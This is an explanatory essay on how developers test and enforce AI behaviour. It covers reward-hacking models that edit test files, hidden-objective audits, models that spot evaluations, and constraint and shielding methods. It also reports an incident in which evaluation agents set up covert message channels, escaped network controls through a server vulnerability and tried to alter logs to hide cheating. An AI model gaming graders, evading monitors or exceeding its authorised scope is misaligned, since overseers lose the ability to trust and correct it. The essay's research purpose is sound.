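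A more independent check used models from another organisation, Redwood Research, which had trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning on coding tasks until it learned to edit the test files. In the comprehensions test, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the reward hacker. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, and Redwood had separately judged that this model took up reward-seeking less strongly. The documents never mention editing test files, so the reward-hacking models seem to have learned something broader than that specific behaviour.

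The method took a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents didn't work. The copies sometimes failed to use what they had learned from the documents in more complicated tasks. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run. More capable models might also notice that someone has planted a belief in them. The difference between 87% and 9% is still hard to explain without some dependence on the grader, because the two copies differed only in their documents.

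### Predicting what a flawed grader will accept

Another approach is to question a model about its grader during training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to everything. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the grader would accept it, and why the grader would accept a wrong one. Two other language models scored the answers.

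Answers about correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, predictions of acceptance at step 47 and explanations of the loopholes at step 103. Frequent hacking began only at about step 164.

The researchers combined these into one score, the share of known hacks for which the model did well on all three questions. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with a high score hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. The score therefore helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed.

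They also took a checkpoint that hacked about 40% of the time and continued training it with a correct grader. Its hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed grader after 80 steps, frequent hacking resumed in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Developers who fixed their grader and checked only the model's behaviour would have thought the problem was gone.

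A high score shows that a model can tell which wrong solutions the tests would let through, an ability that an honest code reviewer also needs. The link to hacking is more than a correlation, though. When Beigi and colleagues removed the matching directions from the model's activations, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. The change had side effects, as the model also produced fewer partly correct solutions and more plain failures. The experiment covered only coding, with loopholes that the researchers knew about. Developers who don't know their grader's loopholes would have no collection of hacks to ask about.

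### Searching for an objective nobody has named

In an auditing game, investigators look for an objective that they don't know in advance. For one such game in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases of reward models and not to reveal this, then asked other teams to find out what was wrong with it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams identified the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Developers have their own training data, so this result is less discouraging for them than for outside auditors.

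Tests on a single model can't establish which methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

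With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool used another language model to write many text openings for the target model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less, and one meant to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

Most of the gain from the best tool came from models trained on documents, where success exceeded 80%. For models trained on demonstrations, the gain was modest, and it largely disappeared after the stronger kind of training against confession. An objective that a model learns from examples may therefore be harder to find than one it learns from documents. Even these results were achieved under favourable conditions, because the investigator knew that there was something to find and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

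### A driving test for objectives

If developers can state the reward function that a system should have, they can ask the narrower question of whether the system's objective agrees with it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for the shortest test that could answer this for any system, as a driving test does for any driver.

Suppose the coding agent's reward is $w_f$ if it fixes the bug plus $w_e$ if it edits the tests. The developers don't know these two weights. They want the agent to fix the bug and leave the tests alone, and it could also do both, do neither, or only edit the tests. It will reliably do what they want if that option beats each of the others:

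$$w_f > 0, \qquad -w_e > 0, \qquad w_f - w_e > 0.$$

The last condition follows from the other two, so developers need to ask only whether the agent prefers fixing the bug to doing nothing, and whether it prefers only fixing the bug to fixing it and editing the tests. The developers never learn the weights, but an agent with both preferences will choose correctly whatever the weights are.

In longer tasks, the test needs a condition for every state $s$, every best action $a$ and every worse action $b$:

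$$\mathbf{w}'^{\top}\big(\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}\big) > 0.$$

Here $\mathbf{w}'$ is the agent's list of weights, and $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ is the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as the developers would want. A standard calculation removes the redundant conditions. The inequality must be strict to rule out the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour. In a small game about reaching a goal on an island without entering the water, two comparisons between routes were enough to certify any agent of the assumed kind.

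The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for some reward, that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows, and that the tester can learn the agent's true preferences. A reward-seeker breaks the second assumption because it cares about the grader's approval, which isn't one of those features. If it expects approval for answering the tester's questions correctly, it will pass, but it may still edit the tests in a repository where that earns approval.

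Developers can't certify exact agreement by observing actions alone, even with the right features, because an agent that sometimes acts at random may choose well when tested and badly the next time it is in the same state.

Brown and colleagues also prove that testing an agent in two specially built environments can verify approximate agreement across every environment with the same states and reward function. This takes fewer experiments than Amin and Singh needed to discover an unknown reward, because the tester needs only a yes-or-no answer. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see the agent's complete policy in it. In a driving simulator, the tester first had to learn the objective from comparisons. One six-question test then classified every agent correctly when a program simulated the human, but accuracy was 72% in a pilot with real people's preferences.

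Developers cannot assume that a language model acts optimally for a short list of known features, and without some such assumption, exact verification is computationally hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

### What 300 clean tests show

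Developers can instead run many tests and accept some uncertainty. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent test, it passes $N$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

For $N = 300$, this is 0.99%. If the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. The approximation $3/N$ is known as the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning behind this rule, that seeing no events does not make the risk zero, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Weaker claims need fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates reinforcement learning policies, calculates that about 45 clean episodes are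 enough to put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

A 1% limit on the failure rate may not be reassuring for a widely used system. With 100,000 sessions a day, it still allows up to 1,000 daily failures. Developers would need about three million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

The tests must also be independent. If the 300 tests consist of 30 situations with ten small variations each, and the system always treats the variations of each situation alike, developers have only 30 independent results, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

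Developers may also want to know whether they have seen all the ways a system fails. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their method lets developers check the estimate after every session and stop when it is low enough. Stopping this way would invalidate the result of the formula above.

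The method treats testing as a gambling game. In its simplest form, a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the chance of a session revealing a new kind of failure is now below 10%. With a moderate stake, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance stays at 10% or more, the game doesn't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below 10%. This takes 62 sessions if none reveals a new kind of failure, and more if any do. The full method averages over many stakes and starting times, so that a bad start doesn't wipe out the gambler's money.

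On about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions containing 538 kinds of failure, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. Rare failures kept appearing long after the common ones had been found.

### When use differs from the tests

These limits apply only to situations drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose the 300 clean tests all used repositories where the coding agent couldn't edit the test files. If the agent can edit test files in 5% of customers' repositories, and always games them there, it will fail in 5% of sessions, five times the supposed limit.

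Developers can correct for a difference between testing and use if they know how large it is. If no situation is more than $B$ times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most $B$ times the rate in testing. With $B = 10$, the 1% limit becomes 10%. Li, Hays and colleagues reweight each result by how much more or less common its task will be in use, which gives a tighter answer but still requires knowing how use differs from testing. If a situation occurs in use but never in testing, $B$ is infinite and the tests set no limit on failures there.

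### Models that recognise tests

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each developer's family of models, the newest did best. Models may also carry this information without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of each of the six models studied.

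The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested could increase its covert actions. This result should worry developers because it means that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

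More realistic tests help, but a model could still reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real use.

Developers can at least check whether a model mentions being tested more often in evaluations than in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model called Beam mentioned tests about as often in safety evaluations as in real traffic, except in a test of resistance to jailbreaks. The report adds that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

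Tests can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises them. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, always behaves well in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Its failure rate across all the tests is then a fifth of its rate in real use, so 300 tests without a failure put an upper bound of about 5% on the real rate, instead of 1%. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no upper bound.

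## What does it take to enforce behaviour that no text defines?

Tests can estimate how often a model departs from the intended behaviour, but developers also have to enforce that behaviour by detecting departures and preventing or correcting them. This requires a criterion that someone can apply to a new case, access to the facts the criterion depends on, and a response that works in time.

Suppose the coding agent makes a failing test pass by changing a file of expected outputs. This is the right fix if the developers meant to change the program's output, but otherwise it hides a bug. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer has to know what the developers intended, which may be recorded only in a discussion the reviewer hasn't seen. The reviewer also has to act before the code reaches customers.

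Enforcement needs an effective response as well as detection, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident shows. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool flagged activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using an internal package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the server had failed, OpenAI took it offline and then restricted what agents could do with it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to exchange messages through the server.

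Establishing the facts also depends on preventing the agent from tampering with the record. Some of the models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

### Citing a rule or finding a similar case

Suppose a reviewer thinks an agent changed expected outputs to hide a bug. If a written rule forbids this, the reviewer can cite it. If there are only recorded sessions, the reviewer has to find the ones that resemble this case and decide which similarities matter.

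An AI working on a file might search recorded expert sessions for guidance. In one session, an expert may have edited the same file because the output format had changed on purpose. In another, an expert working on a different file may have refused to change the expected output because doing so would have hidden a bug. A search for similar text would return the first session, although the second may be the better guide.

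Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose asking experts which differences matter. They began with 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system and discussed them with 20 legal experts. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data. The experts said an appropriate answer would depend on details such as whether children play the games and whether advertisers collect data too. A language model then wrote variants of the question that changed one such detail at a time, for members of the public to judge. The resulting collection of cases shows where a small change in the facts should change the answer. Feng and colleagues intend it to complement written principles, but their paper doesn't test whether it improves a model's behaviour.

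### Deciding by precedent

Courts have long used past decisions to settle new cases. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned this practice into a procedure for people or language models:

1. Retrieve past cases whose text is similar to the new one.
2. Mark each retrieved case as a precedent, or as inapplicable because an important fact differs.
3. Derive the decision from the cases marked as precedents.

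They compared this procedure with written guidelines on two tasks, moderating Reddit comments and rating how toxic social media posts were. The standards came from three Reddit communities and two demographic groups. For four of the five groups, precedents led to significantly more accurate decisions than guidelines did. The improvement was 16.0–23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8–32.9 for language models.

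In all four groups, the improvement was significant only when the precedents were binding, so that the decision followed automatically from the cases marked in step 2. When people looked at the precedents and then decided for themselves, much of the benefit disappeared. Accuracy here means matching a group's standard, so the experiment doesn't show whether that standard was good. If past decisions were biased, binding precedents would reproduce the bias more consistently.

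Precedents can also be used in training. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, fine-tuned small open models on 500 examples of reasoning about harmful requests. The reasoning referred to a long safety code in one version and to a short code with illustrative cases in the other. They attacked the models with a program that keeps rewording a harmful request until the model complies. The attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B 44.4% of the time before this training, 38.0% after training with the long code, and 30.5% after training with cases. For a second model, Deepthought-8B, the figures were 84.0%, 79.9% and 78.6», so cases helped much less. The models trained with cases also gave more helpful answers to harmless requests than those trained with the long code. Because the version with cases also used a shorter code, the experiment doesn't show how much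 of the difference came from the cases.

Even binding precedents leave some decisions open. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges and points out that several rules may fit the past cases equally well. A judge then chooses between them on grounds such as justice or good policy, and gives reasons that guide later courts. A coding agent's recorded sessions usually contain no such reasons. Someone also needs the authority to settle disputed cases. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), which proposes a growing body of "AI case law", raises the question of who that should be.

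### Inferring a rule from demonstrations

The alternative to comparing cases is to extract a rule from them and enforce it. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) shows how to extract rules that classify complete runs as acceptable or unacceptable. Such a rule can depend on the order of events, unlike a Markov reward.

In one example, a robot has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must visit a drying tile before it charges. The robot already knows about charging and lava, but not about drying. A person gives five demonstrations, and an algorithm searches 930 candidate rules for the one that best explains them.

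The algorithm looks for rules that the demonstrator obeys much more often than someone acting at random would. Let $\bar\varphi$ be the share of demonstrations that satisfy rule $\varphi$, and $\tilde\varphi$ the probability that random actions satisfy it. If the demonstrator does at least as well as chance, the score is

$$\bar\varphi \ln\frac{\bar\varphi}{\tilde\varphi} + (1-\bar\varphi)\ln\frac{1-\bar\varphi}{1-\tilde\varphi},$$

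and otherwise it is 0. When every demonstration satisfies the rule, this is just $\ln(1/\tilde\varphi)$. Suppose all five demonstrations satisfy two rules, and random behaviour satisfies one of them half the time and the other 5% of the time. The method's probability for a rule grows exponentially with the score times the number of demonstrations, so it rates the stricter rule $(0.5/0.05)^5 = 100{,}000$ times as probable.

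The search took about 95 seconds and found exactly the missing rule about drying. The robot could then combine it with the rule it already knew by requiring both to hold. Combining or reusing rewards is less reliable. A reward learned from demonstrations kept the robot out of the lava, but sent it through the lava after the researchers removed one charging tile.

The success depends on the list of candidate rules. A rule that allowed only the five recorded runs would score higher than the right one, because random actions almost never satisfy it. The list did not include this useless rule because it contained only short formulas built from tile colours. The researchers also had to know that colours were the relevant features.

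Good demonstrations provide little evidence for rules against rare disasters. Random commands would almost never delete a customer database, so the rule "never delete the customer database" gets a score close to 0 even if every demonstration obeys it. Developers can help by including bad runs. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) uses runs labelled as acceptable or unacceptable and returns a probability for each candidate rule instead of a single answer. Computing time was another obstacle, because a simple search can take exponentially longer as runs get longer. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduced the growth from exponential to polynomial.

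### Extracting a constitution from preferences

A logical formula about coloured tiles is precise, but few people could write one that defines a polite or helpful answer. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) extract principles in ordinary language from people's choices between pairs of responses. They look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible.

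A language model first generates principles that could explain individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then tests how often each principle would have led to the recorded choice, removes those that rarely apply or don't help, and keeps the best.

A language model often agrees with people's choices without being given any principles, so it is hard to tell whether a list of principles has helped. To test this, the researchers reversed all the choices in one dataset and extracted principles from 65 of the reversed pairs. On 65 new pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 66% of the time with the principles and 27% of the time without them. With 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%. The principles clearly helped, but GPT-4o would have scored about 73% in the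 smaller test by simply reversing the answers it gave without them.

The extracted principles describe what people chose, including choices that developers may not want to enforce. In one dataset, the principle of preferring a numbered list matched people's choices in 73.4% of the pairs where it applied, but developers still have to decide whether that preference is a standard or a bias. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several different sets of principles may fit the data equally well, and that none is necessarily the reason for anyone's choices.

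The same list can also lead to different decisions depending on which model applies it and how. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the principles that GPT-4o had extracted from the reversed choices. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied this across three datasets and six model set-ups. They either had a language model read the whole list and choose a response, or judged the responses on each principle separately and took the majority result. The two methods agreed only 73.4% of the time. Different models applying the same principle agreed on which response it favoured 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated judgements by one model.

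Rewriting vague principles raised the agreement between the two methods to 78.4%, but the language model matched people's choices only slightly more often, rising from 64.5% to 65.5%. A developer who enforces an extracted constitution should therefore specify which model applies it and how to resolve conflicts between principles, then test the whole system.

### Limiting violations on average

Once developers have a criterion, they can build it into training. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep the expected total cost below a limit $d$:

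$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward and $J_c$ the expected total cost. A common way to solve this problem is to turn the limit into an adjustable penalty. The *Lagrangian* is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of a unit of cost. The training program improves the policy at the current price, then raises the price if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below.

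Suppose the coding agent can work carefully or fast. Careful work fixes the bug 70% of the time and never changes files outside the task. Fast work fixes it 90% of the time but changes such files in 20% of sessions. The developers will accept this in 5% of sessions. At price $\lambda$, fast work is worth $0.9 - 0.2\lambda$ and careful work is worth 0.7:

| Price $\lambda$ | Best policy at that price | Bugs fixed | Sessions with a violation |
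|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always fast | 90% | 20% |
| 1 | Any mixture | 70–90% | 0–20% |
| 2 | Always careful | 70% | 0% |

The best policy within the limit works fast a quarter of the time, which fixes 75% of bugs and causes violations in 5% of sessions. No fixed penalty for violations singles out this mixture, because all mixtures score equally well at a penalty of 1. The algorithm has to keep adjusting the penalty or choose the mixture directly.

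The exact solution keeps the expected rate of violations within the limit, but does not guarantee that any individual session will be free of them. Over 1,000 sessions, the developers should expect about 50 violations, and the rate may be much higher during training, before the penalty has settled. Large neural networks also only approximate the exact solution. This kind of limit therefore suits computing costs or minor errors better than the deletion of a customer database.

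### Blocking actions in advance

*Shielding* is designed for violations that should never happen. A shield is a program between the policy and the environment that blocks unsafe actions before they take effect. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Developers write the requirement as a logical formula, such as

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{delete} \rightarrow \text{backup}),$$

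which means that at every step, if the agent deletes the database, an up-to-date backup exists.

They also need a simplified model of the environment that lists every possible result of each action. From this, a program builds the shield:

1. Mark every state in which the formula has been violated.
2. Mark every state from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding a marked state, whatever it does.
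3. Repeat step 2 until there are no more states to mark.
4. During use, allow only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

The repeated marking lets the shield look ahead. Suppose the agent can schedule a midnight deletion that it cannot cancel, and backups sometimes fail. Scheduling the deletion doesn't violate the formula, but afterwards the agent may be unable to prevent a violation. The shield therefore blocks the scheduling command if no backup exists yet.

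If the model includes everything that can happen and the agent starts in an unmarked state, no run will violate the formula, even during training and however bad the policy is. But a shield that recognises only the database's own delete command won't stop a script that erases the underlying files. OpenAI's network controls had a similar gap. They blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through a previously unknown vulnerability in the package server.

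The environment model also has to be small enough to analyse, which is difficult when the agent can run any program. A shield can block forbidden actions, such as deleting the database, but it can't make the agent do its job, such as finding the cause of a bug.

### Learning what is forbidden

Both methods need a cost function or a formula, which developers may not be able to write. They can try to learn one from demonstrations by looking for actions that would earn a high reward but that the demonstrator never takes. Scobee and Sastry, in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), assume that the demonstrator's reward is known and add the constraints that best explain why those actions are missing.

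Suppose testing a change directly on the live website would save a programmer an hour. If this were allowed, a noisily rational programmer might do it 60% of the time. The chance of never seeing it in five independent demonstrations would then be $0.4^5$, or about 1%, so its absence strongly suggests that it is forbidden. But suppose the programmer would publish a password file only 0.1% of the time even if nothing forbade it. Five demonstrations would then have a 99.5% chance of containing no leak, so not seeing one is almost no evidence that leaking passwords is forbidden.

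Demonstrations are most informative about prohibitions that stop the demonstrator from doing something they would otherwise do. Developers learn little from them about harmful actions that would never tempt a competent person, although a trained system may have a reason to take those actions.

An inferred constraint can also forbid too much. The programmer may have avoided the live website because they didn't know how to use it. Or they may regard testing there as undesirable but acceptable in an emergency. A learned prohibition would then stop the agent from fixing a serious fault. A person therefore has to check an inferred constraint before it becomes a strict block.

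### Planting exploits and watching for them

Developers can also enforce a standard during training, before a bad habit forms, but this requires noticing when the system earns reward in the wrong way. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, made some kinds of cheating easy to detect by planting opportunities for it. They gave language models text games and a simulated file system. In Wordle, for example, a hidden file contained the answer, and the program recorded a hack whenever the model read it. Other hacks included exploiting a deliberate bug in a game's code and reading or editing an opponent's instructions.

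Across 21 games, 12 models hacked in an average of 17.2% of trajectories, each consisting of three games in a row. Model averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A low rate for one kind of hack didn't predict a low rate for another. GPT-5.4, for example, never read the hidden solution but exploited the planted bugs in 28% of trajectories.

The detection needs no human or AI judge, but the designers had already decided what counted as cheating. The standard Wordle instructions didn't forbid reading other files, and a model might have opened one out of curiosity or triggered a bug by accident. In a separate experiment, explicitly forbidding hacking lowered its rate in all five models tested but did not eliminate it.

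So far, Roth and colleagues have used these environments for evaluation and left training to future work. Developers could withhold reward whenever a planted detector goes off, but a model might learn to avoid only that kind of trap. To test for this, developers would need to keep some planted exploits out of training.

### Auditing the reward model

A planted detector catches only exploits that someone designed. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to find new exploits and a second to detect them. The first, the "Hacker", is a language model trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. The second, the "Auditor", uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good.

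The Auditor learns from good and bad examples. The good ones are responses that people preferred, checked against a separate measure of quality. The bad ones are responses from the Hacker that score higher than the preferred response but don't differ from the rejected response in the way the preferred one does. The two models train against each other, so the Auditor trains on new exploits as the Hacker finds them.

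The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it to adjust the reward in ordinary training:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}.$$

$R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severe the adjustment is. With $\gamma = 1$, a suspicious response with a score of 10 and a probability of 0.2 earns 2, while an honest one with a score of 7 and a probability of 0.9 earns 6.3. (The formula works as intended only for positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

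These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on programming tasks where the model could game visible tests:

| Training | Solutions that game the tests | Pass rate on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a penalty for drift | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With a reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 32.3% | 36.8% |
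| With the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced gaming without reducing success on the hidden tests. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs, so its benefit doesn't come only from having examples of exploits. On a test of flattery, how often the model gave in to a user's wrong opinion fell from 67.6% to 36.4%, close to the 34.1% measured before reinforcement learning.

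Even so, the audited model gamed the tests nearly five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning. The experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find exploits that neither the Hacker nor the frozen Auditor had encountered. The method also needs an independent check of which examples are good, so it can only extend an existing standard to new cases.

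### Enforcement after training

Developers can add further controls when they deploy a model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during the same cybersecurity evaluation. It found that its production harness and system prompt could cut the rate more than a hundredfold, compared with the simpler prompts it uses to evaluate research models. The production system prompt includes an instruction to stay within bounds.

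OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. The comparison changes the software and the instructions together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The result also depends partly on written text. Roth and colleagues found that written prohibitions alone don't stop all hacking.

OpenAI also offers a second model that reviews actions requiring elevated permissions before they happen, and can block them or ask the user to confirm them. OpenAI tested this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. The reviewer may still miss departures from intended behaviour that need no special permission. In May, for example, agents had built their first message board using credentials from OpenAI, without exploiting any vulnerability.

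If these controls are not enough, the developer can withhold the model. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a model protects customers, but it doesn't correct the model's behaviour or remove the risk of using it inside the company. For example, a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

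That same month, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing frontier training, which would apply the check earlier. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer would have to justify going ahead, so a lack of known violations would not be enough. The developer doesn't have to define good behaviour in full, but does have to state some claims precisely enough to check. For example, "the agents in this training run cannot reach the internet" is much easier to state and test than "the agents will do what we would want".
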